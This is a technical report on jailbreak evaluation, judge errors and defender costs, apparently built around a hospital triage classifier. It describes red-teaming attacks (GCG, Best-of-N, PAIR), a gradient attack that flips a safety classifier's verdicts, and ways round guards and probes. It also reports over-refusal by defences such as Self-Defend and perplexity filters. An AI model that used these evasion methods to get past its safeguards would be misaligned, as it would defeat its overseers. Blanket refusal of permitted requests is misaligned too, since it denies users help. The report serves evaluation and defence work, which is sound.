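False successes matter most for robust targets. Suppose a fraction *p* of attempts truly succeed, and the judge misses none of them but wrongly marks a fraction *f* of failed attempts as successes. The first positive verdict is then correct with probability *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *f* at 0.1%, that probability is 91% when one attempt in 100 succeeds and 9% when one in 10,000 does. If a hospital made its classifier a hundred times harder to mislead, judge errors would hide much of the improvement.

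Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar problem in programming tasks where models keep generating code until it passes a set of tests. Harder problems took more attempts and were more likely to end in wrong code that passed. When wrong code was penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

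### When errors cluster or the search exploits them

A judge's mistakes probably cluster on certain messages. Suppose *f* still averages 0.1%, but all the errors fall on a tenth of the messages, at a rate of 1% each. After 2,000 attempts per message, nearly all of that tenth have a false success and the rest have none, so about 10% of messages are affected, compared with 86% if the errors were spread evenly. Clustering therefore inflates the overall success rate less, but repeating the test on the affected messages will keep producing the same wrong answer.

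Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, also let the success rate per attempt vary between requests. They used 100 attempts on each request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, which could avoid nine-tenths of the calls. However, they count every response the judge flags as a successful attack, so the prediction includes the judge's false positives. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with the HarmBench classifier as judge and 88.0% with another judge.

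When the attacker sees the judge's verdicts, *f* is no longer fixed, because the search keeps whatever moved the judge towards "success", including wordings that merely cause it to err. Gao used the HarmBench classifier's open weights to run a gradient attack that added 20 tokens to harmful answers. This turned 21 of 30 confident "harmful" verdicts into "harmless" ones, even though the harmful text itself stayed the same. Those errors are misses, but a similar search could push verdicts the other way.

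If an attack stops at the first positive verdict, a false success can also prevent it from reaching a later rewording that would have worked.

One precaution is to steer the search with one judge and score the result with another. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, using StrongREJECT's trained judge to grade the final answers from an attack guided by the HarmBench classifier's scores. This helps only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes.

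### An audit of 6,642 flagged responses

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, checked how judges perform on the output of real attacks. They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and attacked four open-weight targets: Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B. They used five attacks:

- direct prompting, which repeats the unchanged request
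- GCG, which adds a suffix found by gradient search
- GCG-REINFORCE, which also feeds a judge's scores into that search
- Best-of-N, which makes random character changes and tries up to 10,000 times per request
- PAIR, the iterative rewriting attack

StrongREJECT's judge screened all the responses, and people labelled only those it had flagged as harmful. They scored each from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as harmful, even if the instructions would not work in practice. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid a labelling company for 4,272 more. They checked 90 of the paid assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

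The paper is inconsistent about the total number of responses. The two batches add up to 6,642, the number in the abstract, but another passage gives 6,442. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages must be swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642 and the paper says the counts fall as the harm scores rise. So 78% of the responses StrongREJECT flagged were false positives, according to the human labels.

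The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. To compare attacks and targets, they used 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50%. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% on the larger Gemma's. It had scored 90% in Gao's test. In general, the judges were slightly less accurate on smaller targets' answers.

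Changing the threshold for a positive verdict would not have helped much. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one ranged from 48% for GCG-REINFORCE to 64% for GCG.

Accuracy also depended on the topic. The judges averaged 70% on the 41 requests they handled best. Their average on the full set was 57% according to one passage of the paper and 53% according to another. Some of the difference is probably luck, because the researchers used the same data to choose the 41 requests and to measure accuracy on them.

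These results are for hard cases, since one judge had already marked every response as harmful. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 attempts end in plain refusals that a judge recognises, and it guesses at random on the other 100. Its accuracy over the whole search would be about 99.5%, yet the 50 or so errors could determine the attack success rate. Because of the screening, the audit also can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harm, because a judge that looks for usable instructions will reject answers that the human labellers counted as harmful.

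All four judges were open models trained for safety work. The researchers left out hosted models, partly because providers had suspended accounts over harmful queries. The audit is strong evidence against trusting a small trained judge on contested responses, but it doesn't show that a large hosted judge would do better.

### Multiplying by precision

Schwinn and colleagues correct each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision on that attack. In their main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

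The correction assumes one positive verdict per request. Best-of-N may collect many, and the attack has succeeded if at least one of them is correct. If precision is 22% and a request has ten independent positive verdicts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.78<sup>10</sup>, or 92%. Multiplying by 22% would then make the estimated success rate far too low. But if the attack stops at its first positive verdict, multiplying by precision is correct.

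Gao recommends the same correction for single answers and points out that it cannot repair low recall. The table applies the correction to Gao's four judges:

| Judge | Reported success rate | Multiplied by precision | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 44% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 29% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4% | 7.9% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0% | 2.7% | 45% |

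Qwen2.5-7B flagged 50 answers, 47 of which were harmful. Multiplying that count by the model's precision of 94% removes the three false positives but doesn't add the roughly 223 harmful answers it missed. The correction can therefore only lower the success rate, which was already far too low.

A judge's precision falls when real successes are rarer, so precision measured on one target can't be reused on another. If a safer model gave harmful answers only 5% of the time, the HarmBench classifier's false positive rate of about 16% would push the measured success rate to about 20%. Correcting that rate by multiplying it by the old precision of 83.5% would give 17%, still more than three times the true rate.

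### Asking for more than one positive verdict

Schwinn and colleagues also advise collecting several positive verdicts per request instead of stopping at the first. This works well if the judge's errors are independent. The table shows the chance that a request with no real success will still be judged a success after 2,000 attempts.

| Positive verdicts required | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
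| 1 | 86% | 18% |
| 2 | 59% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 32% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5% | under 0.001% |

Requiring five successes also filters out real weaknesses that are rare. If one rewording in 1,000 truly misleads the classifier, this rule would find the weakness in only 5% of searches, even with a perfect judge. Counting verdicts can't separate real successes from false ones when both are equally rare.

Beyer and colleagues are more optimistic about repeated sampling. Two people checked 400 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, and found a precision of 59% for single answers and 54% for runs with only one positive verdict, though most successful runs had several. Correcting for these errors lowered the success rate of GCG on Llama 3.1 8B only from 65% to 62% with 50 answers per request, and from 32% to 25% with one answer. A precision of 59% would have lowered the 32% to 19%, so the corrected rates don't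 quite match the stated method. The calculation for 50 answers also appears to treat the verdicts on one request as independent, which is doubtful if a judge consistently misclassifies answers on a topic.

Requiring several judges to agree has the same problem. In the audit by Schwinn and colleagues, the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. One judge was 54% accurate overall but only 17% accurate on responses that the other three had all misjudged.

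Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap on a task close to the hospital's, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models from seven developers each judged 1,000 pairs, and the majority label from 100 people served as the right answer. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, *k* judges are worth

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ at 0.39, the nine were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. The sentence pairs came from a dataset built to study human disagreement, so agreement may be more reliable on clearer cases.

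### Estimating the true rate from human labels

A random sample of human labels can correct for both kinds of error. If *r* is the judge's recall,

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

For the safer model above, this gives (20% − 16%) ÷ (97.4% − 16%), or about 5%, which is right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula still works when the true rate changes, because it uses recall and the false positive rate instead of precision. The formula assumes that those two rates stay the same. The audit by Schwinn and colleagues suggests that they often don't, so a tester should label a new sample for each combination of attack and target.

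The formula works poorly for a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when *r* − *f* is small. An error of one percentage point in the reported rate shifts the estimate by 1.2 points for the HarmBench classifier in Gao's test, 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 19 points for Qwen2.5-3B.

In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged none of the defects that human reviewers had confirmed in the work of AI agents, and no formula can recover the true defect rate from such a judge's results. By the same study's calculation, if a judge catches about 20% of defects, a reported rate of 10% could mean a true rate anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the false positive rate.

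In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels gave a confidence interval less than ten points wide. That is manageable for single responses, but measuring *f* for a long search takes far more. A tester who labels 3,000 failed attempts and finds no false positives can be 95% confident only that *f* is below about 0.1%. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000 labels, which would cost $75,000 at two minutes each and $75 an hour. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports the same difficulty in content moderation, where measuring rare violations requires people to check many negatives.

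The hospital can avoid measuring *f* by checking the outcome of each search. A nurse reads every rewording that the judge accepted, which removes the false successes. To find what the judge missed, the nurse also reads the rejected rewordings for a random sample of messages. If 2% of 2,000 attempts flip the label, the nurse reads 40 rewordings for each sampled message, which takes 80 minutes and costs $100 in staff time.

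Sometimes it is better to use the human labels alone. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate improves the estimate only if the true rate lies between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough to help. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

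### What human checking adds to the price

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out what share of items to send to a person, given the price and error rate of a cheaper judge. When the judge costs almost nothing compared with a person, their formula implies that doubling its error rate roughly doubles the number of human labels needed for the same margin of error. Above a certain error rate, people should label everything. For yes-or-no verdicts, that limit is close to *t*(1 − *t*), where *t* is the share of items that are real successes, which gives 16% when *t* is 20% and just under 5% when *t* is 5%.

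The hospital can calculate what its judge's errors cost. Suppose 400 of its 500 messages have no rewording that keeps the meaning and flips the label. The attack makes 800,000 attempts on these messages, and 16,000 of them flip the label by changing the meaning. Whenever the judge wrongly accepts one, a nurse spends two minutes rejecting it, which costs $2.50, and the search continues.

| Share wrongly accepted | False successes to check | Cost of checking |
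|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80 | $200 |
| 2% | 320 | $800 |
| 5% | 800 | $2,000 |
| 10% | 1,600 | $4,000 |

Each percentage point of judge error costs $400. If the judge reads every attempt and the rubric isn't cached, the million calls cost $6,240 more with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Haiku 5.5. Opus would save money only if its rate of wrongly accepting these rewordings were at least 16 percentage points lower than Haiku's.

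The result changes if the judge reads only the rewordings that flip the label, about 20,000 in the whole test. Opus then costs $128 and Haiku about $3, and the $125 difference pays for 50 checks. Opus would be the cheaper choice if its error rate were a third of a percentage point lower than Haiku's.

The cost difference between a small hosted judge and a small local one is even smaller. Over the full million calls, an 8-billion-parameter judge on a rented processor saved $59 compared with Haiku, before setup costs. That would pay for 23 checks, so a local judge that produced 24 more false successes than Haiku would cost more overall.

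## Large and small models as defenders

A small model can be good enough to defend a target if it is trained for the task. A rewriter with 220 million parameters protected a news classifier better than GPT-3.5 did with a plain instruction to paraphrase, and the companies with the largest models screen their own traffic with small classifiers. The third premise therefore holds about as well for defenders as for judges. Measuring how much protection a defender gives is harder, because the defender has to run during every attempt in an attack.

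### The calls each defender adds

A rewriter restores altered text before the target reads it, for example by correcting spelling or replacing odd synonyms. A guard model leaves the text as it is and decides whether to let it through. It can screen the input, the output or both. A multi-round defence queries the target several times. SmoothLLM, for example, sends it randomly altered copies of an input and combines the answers, on the theory that random changes will disrupt a finely tuned attack.

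The table applies the earlier call-count formula to an iterative rewriting attack with 20 attempts, each with one attacker call and one judge call.

| Defender | Extra calls per attempt | Calls per example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 |
| Rewriter | 1 | 80 |
| Guard model on the input | 1 | 80 |
| Guard model on input and output | 2 | 100 |
| Multi-round, with six target answers | 5 | 160 |

The guard model figures are upper limits because attempts the guard blocks never reach the target. A multi-round defence sends all its extra calls to the target, so they cost most when the target is a large hosted model.

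Guard models are better suited to chatbots than to the hospital's triage classifier. They detect harmful content, and a patient's message such as "left arm's gone to sleep lol" contains none. To protect the classifier, the hospital would need a rewriter, or a detector trained on misleading rewordings of its own messages.

### Rewriters for text classifiers

The main rewriting experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and mostly protected classifiers that were already old. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a small rewriter based on Google's T5 model. They ran TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, on the training texts and kept every intermediate version. T5 then learned to restore the original from each version and to leave unaltered text unchanged.

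They tested the rewriter in front of a BERT classifier on four datasets. The attack had no query limit and ran against the rewriter and classifier together, so it could adapt to the defence. Each cell below gives the figure without the rewriter, then the figure with it.

| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary text | Examples TextFooler failed to flip | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.4% / 92.0% | 4.8% / 24.0% | 95 / 137 |
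| Film reviews (MR) | 84.2% / 84.3% | 10.7% / 21.1% | 118 / 140 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 83.5% / 83.0% | 1.1% / 16.1% | 81 / 158 |
| News topics (AG News) | 94.9% / 94.7% | 18.2% / 73.0% | 334 / 520 |

The rewriter barely affected ordinary text, as a defender should, but its protection was strong only on news. It was also weaker against some attacks absent from its training. Against one that uses BERT to choose replacement words, it raised the share of SST-2 reviews that withstood the attack only from 33.9% to 34.2%.

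Larger rewriters did much better. The table gives the average over five attacks on SST-2.

| Rewriter size | Reviews the attacks failed to flip |
|---|---|
| No rewriter | 20.4% |
| 60 million parameters | 21.9% |
| 220 million | 29.4% |
| 770 million | 37.8% |
| 3 billion | 45.9% |

The smallest version was almost useless. The largest is still a small model by the 14-billion-parameter limit used earlier and runs easily on one graphics processor, but the attacks got past it more than half the time. Rewriting is also slower than a defence that retrains the classifier. The 220-million-parameter version needed 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for the retrained classifier, so a million attempts made one after another would take 26 hours instead of six.

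In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) gave the same job to GPT-3.5. With their main prompt, BERT's accuracy on attacked film reviews from IMDb rose from 2.8% to 73.5%, and on attacked news items from 19.4% to 81.3%. RoBERTa, a similar classifier, reached 76.2% and 81.4% with the same defence.

However, the main prompt told GPT-3.5 the correct label, which a real defender wouldn't know, and asked for a sentence that the classifier would give that label. Accuracy on news fell to 78% when the researchers removed the instruction to aim for the correct label, and to 52.7% when they asked only for a paraphrase. The 52.7% figure is the closest to what a deployed defender could do.

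These two studies allow a rough comparison of a small trained rewriter with a large prompted one, because both used TextFooler against BERT on AG News and the undefended classifiers did almost equally badly. The T5 rewriter reached 73.0%, while GPT-3.5's plain paraphrases reached 52.7% even though GPT-3.5 had the easier test. It repaired stored texts written to fool the undefended classifier, whereas Gupta and colleagues let the attack search for texts that would fool the classifier even after rewriting.

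The small model's lead came from training on the right data. A T5 rewriter trained on film reviews reached only 30.8% on news. A hospital would therefore have to attack its own classifier and train on the results, and might have to repeat this for other kinds of attack.

A rewriter can also restore the label without restoring the meaning. One news item in Moraffah and colleagues' examples originally reported that consumer prices fell as a sharp rise in energy costs reversed. After the attack and repair, it reported that prices fell because of a significant increase in energy costs. BERT again classified the item as business, so the repair counts as a success. A similar error in a patient's message could be dangerous. The hospital could limit the risk by giving the repaired text only to the classifier and showing staff the original.

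The sentinel of Lin and colleagues, described earlier as an example of a defender, is the only one of these rewriters tested with both a hosted and a local model. With GPT-3.5, it lowered the average attack success rate over six language tasks from 42% to 13%, and from 49% to 19% against a stronger version of the attack. Results for both models are available on film reviews:

| Sentinel | Standard attack, before and after | Stronger attack, before and after |
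|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (hosted) | 56% / 24% | 75% / 49% |
| Llama 2 7B (local) | 67% / 21% | 48% / 38% |

Llama 2 prevented more of the standard attack's successes, while GPT-3.5 prevented more of the stronger attack's. But the target seems to have changed along with the sentinel, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the sentinel's size.

Some of the sentinel's failures were errors in judging the attack. In one example, the attacker inserted "not" into a favourable review and the sentinel left it there. The paper treats this as a failed repair, but the insertion had made the review unfavourable, so a judge of meaning should have rejected the attack.

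### Eleven defences on small chatbots

Rewriting protects a chatbot less, because the danger lies in what the user asks for, and a good paraphrase preserves that request. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defences on six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. One defence, Self-Paraphrase, made five of the six models answer more unsafe questions than with no defence. Llama answered 31.5% of the unsafe questions with Self-Paraphrase, up from 7.5% without it.

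The researchers measured four things for each defence: how many unsafe questions the model answered, how many harmless ones it refused, how much accuracy it lost on other tasks, and how many tokens it used. The sharpest contrast is between SmoothLLM and Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering it. These are the results on Mistral 7B:

| Measure | No defence | Self-Defend | SmoothLLM |
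|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe questions answered | 28.0% | 1.0% | 27.5% |
| Harmless questions with alarming words refused | 0.4% | 80.8% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary user questions refused | 2.0% | 67.7% | 3.5% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Health exam questions right | 42% | 10% | 41% |
| Output tokens per question | 436 | 468 | 2,627 |
| Response time, relative to no defence | 1 | 1.07 | 6.1 |

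Self-Defend made Mistral safe mainly by making it refuse almost everything. SmoothLLM left Mistral usable but about six times as slow. On all six models, SmoothLLM used about six times as many tokens as running the model undefended, which suggests that it generates six answers per question.

SmoothLLM's poor safety result is weak evidence about its value against attacks. It works by disrupting adversarial changes to a prompt, but Zhang and colleagues tested it on plain unsafe questions from XSTest, which contain no such changes. Their results are a more reliable measure of each defence's cost than of its resistance to attack. The paper also seems to have swapped the sizes of its two question sets, since it reports 250 unsafe and 200 harmless questions but its percentages fit 200 unsafe and 250 harmless.

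The same defence can have very different effects on another model. On Llama, Self-Defend reduced unsafe answers from 7.5% to 1.5%, raised refusals of ordinary questions only from 1.6% to 4.4%, and did not reduce performance in mathematics, but accuracy on health questions still fell from 53% to 14%.

The original 2023 version of Llama Guard also did badly on health questions. It reduced Llama's accuracy on them to 15%, and Mistral's and Qwen2's to about the same level, while all three models' mathematics scores didn't change. The guard may have misclassified medical content as harmful. The share of unsafe questions answered fell by at most four percentage points on any model, and rose on two. Newer guard models are more accurate as judges, but this result is a good reason for a hospital to test any guard on its own messages before using it.

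The paper recommends a perplexity filter as the default for general-purpose assistants. The filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. It takes very little computing and barely changed benchmark accuracy. But the paper also reports that the filter made every model refuse 43% to 45% of ordinary user questions and reduced unsafe answers by less than four points. It may refuse so many user questions because they are often written less carefully than benchmark questions. A perplexity filter would probably be a bad choice for patients' informal messages.

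Zhang and colleagues compared strategies but defended only small, open models, so their results can't show whether a hosted defender does better than a local one.

### What production classifiers cost

Providers have published better evidence on the size of model a guard needs, because they run guards on all their traffic and have to pay for them. In 2025, Anthropic said that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs about 25% as much as running Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's first paper on its trained guards, reported that they added 23.7% overhead and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations.

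*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced that cost. The third column below is an estimate that applies the original 23.7% to the paper's relative figures.

| System | Compute relative to the earlier classifiers | Share of the target's compute | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 24% | 0.073% |
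| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 36% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 7% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.050% |

The estimate for the last system fits the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's summary of the work.

In the staged system, a classifier about a third the size of the main one reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the main classifier. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the pair uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. To save more, Anthropic had to reduce the compute used by the first stage, which it did with a probe.

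A probe is a very small classifier that reads the target's internal activations, the numbers the target already computes as it processes text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter guard model. The probe in their final system passes 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier. If the probe's own compute is counted as zero, the system uses 0.055 times the main classifier's compute per exchange, about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the saving they report.

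On stored attacks, the probe did almost as well as a guard trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than a guard a third that size. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is one reason to have a second stage. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage only detects whether a conversation touches on a sensitive topic such as biology.

Google's results also suggest that a guard doesn't need to be a provider's largest model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

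| Detector | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% |
| Probe | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 3.71% |

Flash is smaller and cheaper than Pro. It missed 9% of short attack requests, compared with 16% for Pro, but raised twice as many false alarms on harmless security questions. Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three, missed 55% of attacks hidden in very long inputs. The error margins are wide, so the order of the first three is uncertain, but the cost difference is clear. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, and a probe backed up by Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

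*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, by Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026), reports an even larger advantage for a specialised probe. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and monitors the company's own 501-billion-parameter model, Beam. The researchers split long agent sessions into single requests, actions and explanations. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe found 93.1% of the harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 acting as a guard that reads the text.

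Part of this lead comes from the test setup. The probe was trained on over a million labelled examples, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt. The same automated procedure also labelled both the training and test data. On isolated requests from another benchmark, all three language models in the comparison did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare. The probe also flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.03% for Kimi K3.

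The paper's headline result is that the probe reduced output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but this doesn't account for the extra graphics processor the probe used. Beam ran on four processors and the probe had its own, so output per processor fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared a processor with Beam, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

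A probe needs access to the target's activations, which providers don't normally give their customers. A hospital could add a probe to an open-weight model on its own servers but not to a hosted model. This is an advantage of running the target locally, whatever the size of the other models in the test. The probe needs upkeep, however, because it is fitted to one version of a model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that routine changes, such as further training or compression, may make a probe unreliable.

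### Why a defender costs more to test than a judge

A hospital can compare judges on saved rewordings, since the text stays the same whichever judge is used. Testing five judges on 500 rewordings takes 2,500 calls, which cost $16 at the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

A new defender changes what the target receives and how it answers, which changes what an adaptive attacker tries next. The hospital therefore has to repeat the whole search for each defender, including the attacker and judge calls. At the earlier prices, a search with a million attempts costs $14,800 if Opus fills all three roles and $370 if Claude Haiku 5.5 does. Comparing five defenders would cost $74,000 or $1,850, respectively.

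A better defender also makes each search longer, as the query counts for Gupta and colleagues' rewriter show.

Unlike a judge, a defender keeps running after the test is over. If the hospital receives 1,000 messages a day, an Opus rewriter would cost about $4 a day and a Haiku rewriter about 10 cents, so neither cost matters much. But for a provider with many millions of conversations, the difference between 24% and 1% overhead is very large.

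For the hospital, false alarms matter more than the bill. A guard that wrongly blocks 0.05% of messages would stop one every two days. SmoothLLM on Mistral refused 2.4% of harmless questions with alarming words, and a guard that blocked messages at that rate would stop 24 a day, some of which could be urgent. The hospital would have to send blocked messages to a nurse instead of rejecting them, and count the nurse's time as part of the defender's cost. It should also measure the false alarm rate on real messages. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes at least 3,000 harmless messages, the same minimum as for a judge, and someone has to confirm that they are harmless.

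### Stored attacks and adaptive attacks

Replaying stored attacks is a much cheaper test. The hospital saves 500 rewordings that fooled the undefended classifier and passes them through each defender. Testing five defenders this way takes 2,500 calls, which cost $10 on Opus or 25 cents on Haiku.

Replaying stored attacks can make a defender look far better than it is, because the attacker stopped searching once the undefended classifier failed and never had to get past the defender. Suppose a defender stops 99% of the rewordings that would otherwise succeed. In a replay with one stored rewording per message, 1% get through. If the defender's errors are independent, an adaptive attacker who finds 100 such rewordings of the same message has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

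Alfano and colleagues' replay shows the same gap between results counted by attempt and by example. They took attacks on Beam by an automated agent from the security company Gray Swan and checked which ones the probe would have flagged. With the probe, the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour the attacks covered, 16 still had at least one unflagged success, down from 77, so the attack success rate by behaviour fell from 88% to 18%. The agent had no feedback from the probe, as the researchers point out, so an adaptive attack might do better.

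The quality of the attacker also affects the result. In another experiment, Alfano and colleagues attacked Beam with 100 harmful objectives, using up to 256 queries for each. Their agent achieved 84% of the objectives, while PAIR, an older rewriting attack, achieved 54%, so testing with PAIR alone would have made Beam seem much safer.

Lin and colleagues had an attacking model and their sentinel take turns altering and repairing the same film reviews. Accuracy was 96% after the sentinel's first repair and fell to 56% when the attacker altered the repaired text. The 56% was measured before the sentinel had processed the new text, so it doesn't show how well the sentinel performs against an adaptive attack. After each of the sentinel's next four repairs, accuracy was between 84% and 91%. Some of the attacker's changes, such as "appreciate" to "depreciate", also reversed the meaning, so a changed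 label wasn't always wrong.

Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, although Google has put probes informed by the work into production. Anthropic's final system held up better. Human testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the earlier classifiers.

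Even a test of that size leaves some doubt about the improvement. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 weaknesses on average, but by chance they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The new system's lower cost is therefore more certain than its greater resistance to attack.

Replays are still useful for ruling defenders out. If a defender misses many stored attacks, the hospital can drop it after spending only a few cents or dollars, then run the adaptive search only on the one or two defenders that remain.

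### Do open weights make a defender weaker?

Open weights help an attacker, because someone with a copy of the defender can practise on it with no query limit and no provider watching, and can study its parameters as well as its answers. A hosted defender exposes much less to outsiders. Gupta and colleagues make a related point about rewriters: an attacker who sees only the final classifier's output has less information than one who also sees the rewriter's scores.

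But the same access lets independent researchers find a defender's faults. The audit that found several guard models performing close to chance on contested answers covered only open models. Outsiders who want to test a hosted defence thoroughly usually need the provider's cooperation. Anthropic gave the British and American government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI access for such testing, but most of the published figures on its classifiers come from Anthropic itself.

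The hospital could also keep its local defender private by training a rewriter from an open model and not releasing the resulting parameters. This gives some protection, but attacks developed on one classifier often work on others built for the same task.

The value of keeping a defender's parameters secret depends on who might attack it. People attacking a public chatbot will study any defence they can download, so its operator has a good reason to keep the parameters private and invite outside testers. Patients will not study the parameters of a hospital's rewriter, so the hospital probably benefits more from being able to test an open defender as often as it likes than from secrecy.

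## What a hosted provider may keep, read and forbid

A US hospital can usually send patient messages to a hosted judge lawfully if it signs the right contract and uses the right settings. The fourth premise in the case for local models, that some data must not go to a provider, therefore applies to less data than it might seem. It does hold for some research datasets and for test questions that lose their value once outsiders have them. Providers may also suspend accounts that send harmful text, which can rule out a hosted judge even when none of the data are private.

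### What an adversarial test sends out

| What leaves the organisation | Who could be hurt if it leaked |
|---|---|
| Patients' messages and thousands of rewordings of them | The patients, and the hospital that owes them confidentiality |
| Rewordings that fool the target | People who rely on the target, if an attacker gets hold of them |
| Unpublished test questions | Anyone who later trusts scores on those questions |
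| Harmful requests and answers | The public, if an answer contains working instructions |

In the hospital's test, every judge call contains the patient's original message, so 2,000 attempts send the same message to the provider 2,000 times. Each request gives the provider another chance to store the message, though the repetition exposes no additional patients.

The provider also receives the results of the search. If the judge receives only the rewordings that flip the classifier's label, its 20,000 calls give the provider a list of inputs that change the classifier's answer, with a verdict on each. This matters little for triage, because patients have no reason to attack the classifier, but an attacker could use the same kind of list to get past a fraud or spam filter.

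### What the three largest providers keep

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise not to train models on business customers' data without permission. This has been the default for OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs call its models, since March 2023. Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes the same commitment for data Anthropic retains, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* makes it for every model the platform manages. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* promises Google won't use prompts from paid services to improve its products.

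These promises don't extend to personal accounts. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, individual Claude users choose whether Anthropic may use their data to improve its models. If a nurse tries out a judging prompt by pasting a patient's message into a personal account, that account's terms apply to the message instead of the hospital's.

The providers differ more on storage. The table gives their terms as of late 2026 for ordinary text requests. For Google it covers most Gemini models on Google Cloud, as set out in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Anthropic's storage periods come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*

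| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Cached for up to 24 hours |
| Flagged prompts | Longer if needed to prevent harm, with no stated limit | Up to 2 years | Up to 90 days |
| Zero data retention | With approval | With approval | Customer must turn off caching and avoid abuse logging |
| Where models can run | US and Europe, plus the United Arab Emirates for a few models | US only, or anywhere | Region that the customer selects |
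| Where data are stored | Region that the customer selects | US | Region that the customer selects |

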